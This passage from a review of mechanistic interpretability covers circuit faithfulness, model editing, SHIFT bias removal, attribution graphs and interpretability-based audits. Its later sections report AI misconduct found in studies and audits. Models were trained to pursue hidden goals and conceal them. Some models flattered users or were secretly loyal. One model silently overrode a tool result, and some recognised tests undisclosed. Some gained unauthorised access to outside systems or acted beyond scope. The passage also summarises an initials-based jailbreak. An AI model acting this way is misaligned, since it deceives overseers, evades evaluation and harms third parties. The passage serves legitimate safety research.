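They tested this on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions on many subjects, with a 1-billion-parameter Llama. Circuits of 5,000 edges, 1.3% of the model's edges, reached an average NDF of 0.6. Plain EAP-IG needed about 200,000 edges, or about half of them, to match that score.

Choosing the best of ten circuits by the same score used to measure success favours lucky ones, and adding more paraphrases can only raise that score. Wu and Barez offer some evidence that luck doesn't fully explain the results. For a randomly chosen IOI query, the same 66 edges appeared in all its 500-edge circuits and in the circuit for the whole task, which would almost never happen by chance. They also removed gender-related features that they found in the circuits for 32 sentences on which GPT-2 small was biased. The gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she" was initially 0.54.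 Removing features found in the most faithful circuits reduced it by 0.063, compared with 0.011 for the least faithful. The more faithful circuits were better for finding relevant features, although most of the bias remained.

A claim about one prompt avoids the problem of mixed mechanisms, but it is much easier to satisfy. A query circuit has to match only one number, while a circuit for a whole dataset has to work on hundreds of prompts, so more circuits are likely to pass. The claim also leaves open whether the model would treat a similar prompt the same way. A query circuit might help an auditor explain why the job applicant with a career break was rejected. To predict what happens to the next applicant, the auditor would need the circuit to transfer to other letters, and would have to test whether it does.

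## Specificity and repair: whether knowing the place lets one fix the behaviour

Suppose the auditor of the hiring model has found a circuit for the career-break penalty, and the circuit also accounts for the penalty in new letters. The developer now wants to remove the penalty by changing the circuit. Even if the circuit is perfectly faithful, this repair could fail in any or all of three ways. It might stop the penalty only for some wordings of the letter. It might damage the model's other abilities if the circuit has low specificity, meaning that its components also serve other behaviours. And it might not last, because other components could take over or further training could restore the penalty.

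### Stable circuits that serve every task

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Michael Li and Nishant Subramani compared the circuits for six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about objects' colours, and the easy and challenging sets of ARC science questions. They used five models of roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored the model's nodes and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit, $C_i$. The task's circuit, $S$, consists of the nodes that appear in at least half of the prompt circuits. They measured consistency as the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

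$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

To measure specificity, they set a whole circuit to zero and recorded the loss of accuracy. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the loss on task $A$ after removing the circuit for task $B$, the specificity gap for $A$ is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

Suppose that removing the addition circuit lowers the model's addition score by 60 points, and removing one of the other five circuits lowers it by 58 points on average. The gap is 2 points. The addition circuit clearly matters for addition, but the other circuits matter almost as much on average.

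Li and Subramani did this at two levels of detail. The coarse graphs had 234 to 1,188 nodes, each a whole attention head or MLP layer. The fine graphs had 229,376 to 350,208 nodes, each a single neuron in an MLP layer. They scored the nodes with EAP-IG and with relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the ordinary gradient with one computed by modified rules.

| Measure | Scoring method | Heads and MLP layers | Single neurons |
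|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse | RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Mean specificity gap | EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Mean specificity gap | RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and layers stay much the same from prompt to prompt, but removing one hurts other tasks about as much as its own. Removing a circuit of neurons mostly hurts its own task, but such a circuit contains less than 5% of what the model uses on a typical prompt. Neither granularity therefore gives a developer a part that is both reliably involved in a behaviour and specific to it.

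Much of the sharing is in MLP layers. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama, 14 of the 17 components common to all six task circuits were MLP layers. Each of these layers contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can depend on the same layer while using different neurons. Li and Subramani also consider the possibility that models apply the same general operations to many tasks. In either case, deleting a shared layer would be a poor way to repair one behaviour, because other tasks depend on that layer too.

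Targeting only the components that two circuits don't share rarely makes an intervention more specific. When the researchers removed the components exclusive to one task of a pair, performance on the other tasks usually fell at least as much as performance on that task. Addition was the exception, losing 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25%.

The circuits also depend on the method used to find them. For the same task, the coarse circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had a Jaccard index of only 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. Changing the scoring method therefore altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

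Researchers usually obtain learned features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features respond to a recognisable concept. In the one model on which Li and Subramani tried them, features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent, so they did little to combine the advantages of both granularities.

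The results were similar when the researchers replaced activations with averages instead of zeros. Removing the neuron circuit for IOI left IOI accuracy unchanged, but this is probably because the neuron graphs leave out the attention heads, which do the essential copying on that task. The experiments also test deletion, a blunt kind of repair. A developer could instead change how a component responds to one kind of input, as methods for editing facts try to do.

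### Editing a fact where the model does not store it

In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues published causal tracing, a technique for locating facts in a language model, and ROME, a technique for rewriting them. Their work suggested that localisation and repair go together. Causal tracing is activation patching with random noise as the corruption. In a prompt such as "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", the researchers add noise to the university's name, then restore the clean activations of a few neighbouring layers. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability of "Spain" that this recovers.

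ROME changes one weight matrix in one MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer to a factual question. Meng and colleagues chose the layer using tracing results averaged over many facts, and the edits worked well.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether tracing predicts editing success for individual facts. They tried ROME at nine layers on 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J knew. They scored each edit by the fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that it achieved. At layer 6, the usual choice, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). At most other layers there was almost no relationship. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

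These percentages partly reflect ROME's average score of above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got the same result when they scored paraphrases or similar facts that the edit should leave alone, and when they used a second model, a second dataset and other editing methods. Tracing also barely helped when they erased facts, where location might be expected to matter most. It helped most on an artificial task designed to resemble causal tracing, in which the edit makes the model give the right answer to a noised prompt, but even there it explained only about 3% more of the variance.

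They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model accumulates in others. Suppose layers 16 to 20 together add 5 to the logit of "Spain". If an edit makes layer 6 add 12 to the logit of "Sweden", the model answers "Sweden", even though the edit has not changed the layers that supply "Spain". On this hypothesis, a given fact is stored in only some of the layers that could store it.

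The finding counts against using causal tracing to choose where to edit. It also undermines the common practice of validating a localisation by editing the component and showing that the behaviour changes, because the same edit might have worked just as well somewhere else.

Tracing looks for where information about the fact is present during a normal run, whereas editing requires knowing where a change would alter the answer. These places can differ, so a mismatch between them doesn't show that the tracing was wrong. Tracing also pointed to the last token of the subject's name, and ROME does work better on average when it targets that token. Even a successful edit may leave the old fact in the model. In the example with Spain and Sweden, a prompt that doesn't trigger the change in layer 6 could still produce "Spain".

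### Editing where the model looks the fact up

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested a different kind of localisation against this problem. They argue that methods which trace effects on the output tend to select components that turn a fact into an answer in the required format. If an edit changes only those components, the fact remains in the model, and a prompt that asks for a different format may still retrieve it. They therefore looked for what they call the fact lookup mechanism, the earlier MLP layers that supply the fact.

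Their main experiments used a dataset of 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. To find the lookup layers, they trained a simple classifier after every layer to predict an athlete's sport from the model's activations, and chose the layers where accuracy rose quickly. They then trained only those layers so that the model would give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. The training also rewarded the model for keeping the other athletes' sports and for predicting ordinary text. For comparison, they trained layers chosen by causal tracing, randomly chosen components, and the whole model. The three models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

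The edits trained the model to complete a sentence that names one of the athletes and ends with "plays the sport of". When Guo and colleagues asked about the same athletes in multiple-choice form, only the edits to the lookup layers carried over to any meaningful degree. Their accuracy in giving the new answer exceeded that of every other selection by more than 40%. These edits were also the most robust on general facts, for which the researchers had to find the lookup layers by path patching. The choice of layers mattered much less when the researchers edited the model to answer "golf" for every player of one sport.

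This complicates Hase and colleagues' conclusion without contradicting it. They had tested paraphrases, but the model still answers a paraphrase by completing a sentence, which is closer to the original edit than answering a multiple-choice question is. Guo and colleagues also found that localising by causal tracing was often no better than training the whole model, but that knowing which stage of the computation a layer belongs to did help.

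However, the lookup mechanism is a set of whole MLP layers, and Li and Subramani found such layers in the circuits for all kinds of tasks. If the edits spared other knowledge, that was partly because the training objective explicitly protected it, and editing only those layers would not have been enough to protect it.

### Using an edit to find the features

Circuit-Diff reverses the usual order by making an edit first and then looking for changes in the attribution graph. Friedman and Song made their edits with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads an edit over several layers.

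The raw comparison is of little use because, over 500 edits, an average of about 94% of the features in the graph counted as newly active. Friedman and Song therefore measured how much features changed on prompts about similar facts that the edit should not affect, and kept only those that changed more on the edited prompt. This left 14.0% of the graph associated with the new answer and 3.2% with the old one.

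To test whether the selected features cause the answers, they changed the features' activations directly in the unedited model, for 24 edits. With the top 5% of features, and without the filter for similar facts, strengthening the features associated with the new answer raised its logit by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for an equal number of features chosen only for their influence on the answer. Suppressing the features associated with the old answer lowered its logit by 42.4, but suppressing features chosen by influence did about as well (41.3). With the filter, the features chosen by influence were better for suppression, lowering the logit by 35.3 compared with 24.8.

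Circuit-Diff helps find features that can produce a new answer, but it offers no clear advantage for finding what to remove, which is what a developer trying to fix an unwanted behaviour usually wants to know.

The location of the features also bears on the puzzle about editing. When the edit moved the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, features for Rome appeared mainly in layers 7 to 10, within the range that MEMIT edits, with some in later layers. The features for Paris that vanished were mostly in layers 15 to 25, so the edit silenced them by changing what reached them from earlier layers. This is another way an edit can affect layers it doesn't change directly. The new features therefore partly show where the edit put Rome rather than where the model had stored Paris. The readable substitute for the MLP layers also fits the edited model less well, because Friedman and Song used one that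 other researchers had trained on the original model.

### Removing an unwanted cue from a classifier

The clearest case of a circuit leading to a repair comes from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by recognising gender alone. Their method, SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), has four steps:

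1. Find the circuit of SAE features behind the classifier's accuracy on the training data. It contained 67 features.
2. Read texts that activate each feature and judge whether it has anything to do with the profession. They judged that 55 did not.
3. Set those features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased data.

The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, "matches gender" is how often the classifier's answer fits the person's gender. This should be 50% if the classifier ignores gender. The worst group is the combination of gender and profession with the lowest accuracy.

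| Classifier | Correct profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed instead | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

After retraining, the repaired classifier did about as well as one that had never had the bias. To repair it, Marks and colleagues needed a person who could recognise which features were irrelevant, but they didn't need examples of male nurses or female professors. They couldn't do the same with neurons because almost none made sense to a reader. Removing the neurons in the table worked much less well, even though the researchers had used the balanced data to choose them.

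Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the test on larger models. Without retraining, SHIFT reached 72.8% accuracy on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 77.1% on the 9-billion-parameter version. A simple classifier using a small number of SAE features reached 90.5% and 95.0%. SHIFT had removed the reliance on gender in both models, so its lower accuracy came from damage to the intended task. Retraining raised its accuracy to 94.2% and 96.0%, which suggests that the models still held the information about professions but the classifier had to learn to use it.

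SHIFT also relies on a person's judgement of what a feature does, which can be unreliable. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives a preliminary example with two features that both respond to the word "green" and seem to promote it. Suppressing one changed the model's answer to a question about the colour of grass from "Green" to "Red". Suppressing the other did not affect that answer, but changed the model's answer about the code for green on a web page.

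The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar-looking features and asked which feature in each group would change a particular answer. They scored its rankings from 0 (the right feature always first) to 1 (always last), so guessing would give 0.5 on average. Opus scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activate each feature most strongly, which is barely better than chance. Also showing it the later features that each one feeds into improved the score to 0.381. Knowing a feature's connections helps predict whether removing it will have an effect, though the test was small and the score was still far from perfect.

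### Models trained to have small circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI changed the model instead of the method of searching for circuits. They trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had only a few connections, which made the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

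Researchers devised 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, and searched for the smallest set of nodes that could do each task when every other node was fixed at its average activation. Among models that predicted code equally well, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models. Removing a circuit's nodes severely reduced performance on its task, so the rest of the network could not make up for the loss.

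One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, determines whether a string is closed with a single or a double quotation mark. It is small enough to describe completely. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening quotation mark, and another identifies its type. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string.

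Gao and colleagues used another circuit, which determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, to predict an error. The circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give 0.02. The researchers therefore expected the model to omit the second closing bracket in long lists, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. The researchers also made the sparse model close a list incorrectly by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before it.

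These circuits come much closer to what a repair needs, but even they are not fully separate from the rest of the model. The quotation circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections that its four main components have, and only some of its nodes have the same meaning across all the training data. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models make sense individually, which isn't true of dense models. It also reports that a single weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so a developer who understands a weight's role in one circuit may still break another by changing it.

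The main obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models. To get partly around this, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. When they changed the signal for the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second example, about whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. Both were temporary changes to activations on chosen prompts, so they show some control over the dense model but not yet a repair.

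### Whether a removed behaviour comes back

A behaviour can survive the removal of its main components without further training, as the backup name movers in GPT-2 small show. An edit can also leave the old information in place. After Guo and colleagues changed the athletes' sports in layers chosen by causal tracing, the models gave the new answer, but a classifier could still read the original sport from the activations in early layers with almost 100% accuracy. Edits to the lookup layers left the least trace of the original sport, and the new one appeared earlier in the network.

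To test whether the old answers could return, the researchers split the athletes whose facts had been edited into two halves. They retrained the model on the true sports of one half and tested it on the other. Knowing one athlete's sport is little help in predicting another's, so a model that had lost the facts should gain little from the retraining. Retraining recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

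This is direct evidence that where one edits affects how long the edit lasts, but it comes from a single task. On general facts, the models relearned almost nothing, wherever the edit was made. When the edit had reassigned every athlete in a sport to golf, they relearned easily, again wherever it was made. This is unsurprising, because retraining on half the basketball players is enough to teach a model what to say about the rest. Guo and colleagues also cite earlier work in which examples in the prompt brought back unwanted knowledge without any retraining.

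SHIFT provides some evidence in the other direction. Its optional last step retrains the classifier on data in which gender still perfectly predicts profession, so training still rewards using gender. Even so, the classifier's agreement with gender fell slightly, from 54.0% to 52.0%. Evidently it could not easily recover gender from the remaining features. But the 55 features stayed at zero throughout, so the language model could not rebuild them. It might do so if a developer removed the features once and then trained the whole model further.

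## What circuits have contributed to audits of deployed models

Most of the evidence so far comes from small models or simple tasks. Commercial models are much larger, and an auditor has to explain behaviour that doesn't fit a sentence template. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published attribution graphs, a method for tracing circuits in such models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic had released five months earlier.

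### How to build an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows the steps that lead to one output token on one prompt. One of Lindsey and colleagues' examples is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might first work out that the state is Texas, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data. To find out, the researchers proceed as follows:

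1. Train a substitute for the MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. It learns to reproduce the layers' outputs from a large set of features, few of which are active at once. The one for Haiku has 30 million.
2. Correct the substitute for the prompt under study. Whatever it fails to reproduce goes into "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. The researchers also fix the attention patterns and the normalisation divisors at their values from the original run.
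3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one and to the output.
4. Prune the nodes and edges that matter least to the output.
5. Read texts that activate the remaining features, label them, and group those that play the same role.
6. Suppress or activate these groups in the original model, and check whether the effects fit the graph.

In the first step, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x^{\ell}$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, the features' activations $a^{\ell}$ and the reconstructed MLP output $\hat y^{\ell}$ are

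$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The transcoder learns the matrices $W$, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training penalises inaccurate reconstructions and too much feature activity.

Fixing attention and normalisation in the second step makes the third one simple, because the direct effect of one feature on another is then linear. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

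$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ the strength of the connection on this prompt. The total input to a feature is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature that promotes "Austin". The edge is then 2. If a "capital" feature adds 1.5 and error nodes add 0.5, the total is 4, of which the researchers can explain 3.5.

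Around a hundred features are active at each token position, and even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and lowers the share of behaviour the graph explains by 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the published diagrams are much simpler than the graphs they are based on.

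The graph for the Dallas prompt contains a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin", alongside a shortcut. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. They then suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features found with a prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", as expected if it looks up the capital of whichever state it has represented.

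The method guarantees some of the agreement between graph and experiment. During an intervention, the researchers hold the layers up to a chosen point at the altered values, so the effects on features before that point have to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's output. The corrected substitute also reproduces the original model's output exactly, but only because the error nodes make up any difference, so this match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way. Without the corrections, Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which excluded prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident.

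### A hidden goal in a version of Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues also examined a version of Haiku that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal concerning reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The training data included documents about an invented Oxford study, according to which all reward models share certain biases, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on most of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

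One transcoder feature represented the biases described in the study. It was active in all 100 short conversations the researchers tried, whatever the subject, but in only one when they presented the same questions and statements without the human-assistant conversation format. The model thus represented the biases whenever it was playing the assistant.

One of the invented biases favours poems that end with a rhyme about the poem itself. The model often added such a rhyme, although it hadn't been trained to. In the graph for the first word of the rhyme, features for the biases combined with features for poetry, and suppressing the bias features lowered the probability of the rhyme from about 48% to 12%. In another conversation, the model listed some law schools and then told the user either to call 911 after witnessing a crime (42% of samples) or to vote (56%). Suppressing the bias features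 lowered these figures to 6% and 0%.

This is good evidence that several odd behaviours, including some that nobody had trained into the model, share one cause. But the researchers had two advantages that an auditor looking for an unknown goal would not have. They knew about the goal beforehand, and their transcoder had learned its features from data that included the invented study.

Lindsey and colleagues also had a clear idea of what they would find when they compared Haiku's written reasoning with its internal computation, which they say made the test easier than many real audits. In the prompt, a user asked Haiku to multiply cos(23423), which it can't calculate, by 5 and suggested that the result was 4. Haiku wrote down 0.8 as the cosine. According to the attribution graph, it got this number by working backwards, dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers suggested other answers, the reasoning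 changed to arrive at those instead. The graph didn't show why the model used the user's hint at all.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and they believe that even in these they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

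The method copies attention patterns from the original run, so a graph can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did. This major omission affected the analysis of a jailbreak in which the user asked for dangerous instructions and hid the key word in the initials of other words. Haiku spelled out the word and began to comply, then refused at the start of its second sentence.

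The graph for the start of the refusal included features that respond to a new sentence. When the researchers switched these features off but kept attention fixed, the model still refused, mostly without saying "However" first. When they let attention change in response, the model continued to comply. The graph therefore contained the right features but omitted the main route by which they led to the refusal, which was their effect on attention.

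Even so, the analysis produced a useful prediction. If the model tends not to refuse until it begins a new sentence, telling it not to use punctuation should delay the refusal. The researchers tried this, and the jailbreak became somewhat more effective. A developer could use such a finding to look for similar weaknesses.

Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features, because they trace only what contributed to an output. An auditor investigating why a safeguard failed needs to know which features should have been active. In the jailbreak, the graph couldn't explain why Haiku did not refuse as soon as it had spelled out the word. Lindsey and colleagues had to look for refusal features separately, and found two plausible ones that were only weakly active. They suspected that the model had not yet combined the dangerous word with the request for instructions. Artificially activating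 a feature for that combination could make the model refuse at once.

In preliminary work from November 2025, Anthropic researchers traced some of the missing attention to specific features in Haiku. They gave the model 129 two-choice questions, all of which it normally answered correctly. When they added a statement suggesting that the user meant harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%. The researchers found that harm features, which affect the attention heads' keys, combined with a refusal feature in the queries to reduce attention to the correct answer. Suppressing the refusal feature alone restored accuracy to 93%.

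An attribution graph with fixed attention could not have produced this explanation, which is also unusually compact for a model of this size. But a developer would have to check whether suppressing the feature also weakens refusals the model should make.

### What helped an automated auditor most

The Haiku studies show that researchers can sometimes explain a behaviour they already know about, but an auditor often has to discover the behaviour first. *AuditBench* measures how well different tools help auditors discover behaviours, using 56 versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a particular country.

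The researchers trained four models for each behaviour, two on conversations that demonstrate it and two on invented documents that describe it. They then trained all four not to confess, using a weaker method for one model in each pair and a stronger method, which explicitly penalised confessions, for the other.

The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questions the target model using whatever tools it has until it has written 25,000 tokens, then submits ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeds if another language model judges at least one guess correct. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every combination of target and tools.

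| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries and transcripts from an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues plain text outside the chat format, which may bring out information it has learned not to reveal as an assistant. The improvement came from the helper model, because the same three techniques scored only 34.5% to 35.0% when the agent had to write its own prompts. Most of the gain came from targets trained on documents, where text completion with a helper succeeded in more than 80% of runs. The gains on targets trained on conversations were modest.

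Five of the tools used the model's internals. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on targets trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, but made little difference on targets trained on conversations. Sparse autoencoder features, which are similar to the units in attribution graphs, provided little benefit on any type of target. Tools that produced accurate clues when tested alone didn't always help the agent. Sometimes it hardly used the tools, missed the clues among irrelevant output, or failed to turn the clues into a guess.

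*AuditBench* doesn't test attribution graphs, since none of the five tools traces a circuit, but it does show why they would be hard to use at this stage of an audit. Circuit tracing starts from an output that needs explaining, and here the agent must first find that output among everything the model could write. The three best tools give the agent more outputs to look at. The benchmark is also limited because the behaviours were planted and the agent runs on one of Anthropic's smaller models.

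### Turning activations into text

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a tool that makes internal activity much easier to search. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation vector from the residual stream and writes a description of it. The second reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the vector. The researchers train both to make the reconstruction $\hat h$ as close as possible to the original $h$, and report the fraction of variance explained:

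$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. A value of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing this average, and 1 means it is perfect. The trained NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This score does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train the copies on summaries written by another Claude model so that the descriptions start out readable. After training, the descriptions are usually right about the theme of a text but often contain false details. For instance, a description of a passage on Korean historical records named a source that the passage did not mention. Claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

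Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the NLA descriptions referred to the user as a Russian speaker long before the model switched languages, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples in the data. They traced the fault to training data, which developers can correct, without identifying a circuit.

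NLAs also revealed signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without mentioning it. The researchers checked 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as showing awareness if any of the NLA descriptions did. This happened in 4% of transcripts from Anthropic's own coding sessions, or two conversations, both about designing tests. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned being tested. Researchers can't directly observe whether the model believed it was being tested, but the measure rose and fell as expected when they steered the model towards or away from such awareness, and it never rose when they rewrote prompts to be more realistic.

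Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an auditing agent the version of Haiku with the hidden goal. With an NLA, the agent could discover that the model was exploiting known biases of reward models, without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, because they revealed features for individual quirks, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

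Both tools were trained on general data that did not include the invented study, but the NLA had an advantage because the researchers built it from a copy of the model, which had already learned about the study. In earlier experiments, an autoencoder had helped when its training data included the documents. The success of Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graphs on this model may therefore have depended on their transcoder's training data including those documents too. The layer also matters, since an NLA for a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the connection with reward models.

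An NLA describes what the model represents at one point, but not how the model computes it or what happens to it next. The NLA is itself an opaque language model, and it could infer something that the activation does not contain. It also takes a lot of compute, since it writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens.

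### A circuit as a check

During the audit of Opus 4.6, researchers noticed that the model sometimes disregarded surprising results from its tools. In one test, a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although it had been instructed to report results accurately.

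NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool and returned to that answer afterwards. They also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive the user.

They then used an attribution graph to check the account. Features for a number ending in 91 were already active while the model was processing the problem. When the model produced the answer, it attended to both this earlier result and the tool's output, but more strongly to the earlier result. The graph therefore supports the claim about where 491 came from. It provides less evidence about deception, because a model that intended to hide the disagreement could also rely on its own calculation.

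Here the circuit provided a second kind of evidence about one output. The researchers recommend using NLAs to form hypotheses, then testing them with methods that may require more resources. This order suits attribution graphs because the auditor already has a specific output and a specific claim about its cause. The auditor would need evidence from more than one prompt to predict when Opus will disregard other tools.

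### Investigating real incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests and had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the first three cases by having agents search about 141,000 transcripts, but this search missed a set that included the fourth. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. It found no other case of similar severity.

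A separate investigation, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), examines tests of Claude Mythos 5 at the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute deliberately gave the model internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations.

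Circuit tracing could not have replaced the search for these incidents, but it might help explain them. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which parts of the context drove its decisions. Reading activations can suggest what the model was "thinking". To find out which parts of the context mattered, investigators need to intervene, but they can do that without a circuit by editing the context and running the model again. An interpretability team's involvement is therefore not evidence that anyone traced a circuit. The tool-result case is a clearer example of what circuits add to an audit, and in that case the graph confirmed a hypothesis that had come from elsewhere.

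### Why two laboratories changed direction

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Smith and colleagues say they now try to solve problems that are directly relevant to making advanced AI go well and particularly suited to their skills, and that they measure progress empirically. In a talk the next day, Nanda described testing ideas on proxy tasks, which stand in for important safety problems but give measurable results on current models. He named Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence.

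This approach doesn't rule out circuits, but a circuit has to be more useful than simpler methods such as steering. In the experiments on Opus 4.6's awareness of tests, researchers subtracted the model's activations on a neutral prompt from its activations on a prompt saying it was being tested. Adding or subtracting this difference changed how much awareness the NLA detected, and the researchers didn't need to know which components produce it.

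Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey writes that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand models' mechanisms fully, by breaking models into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now gives more priority to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models may become harder to monitor by reading what they write. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already monitors models with the help of tools that turn activations into text, though Lindsey doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

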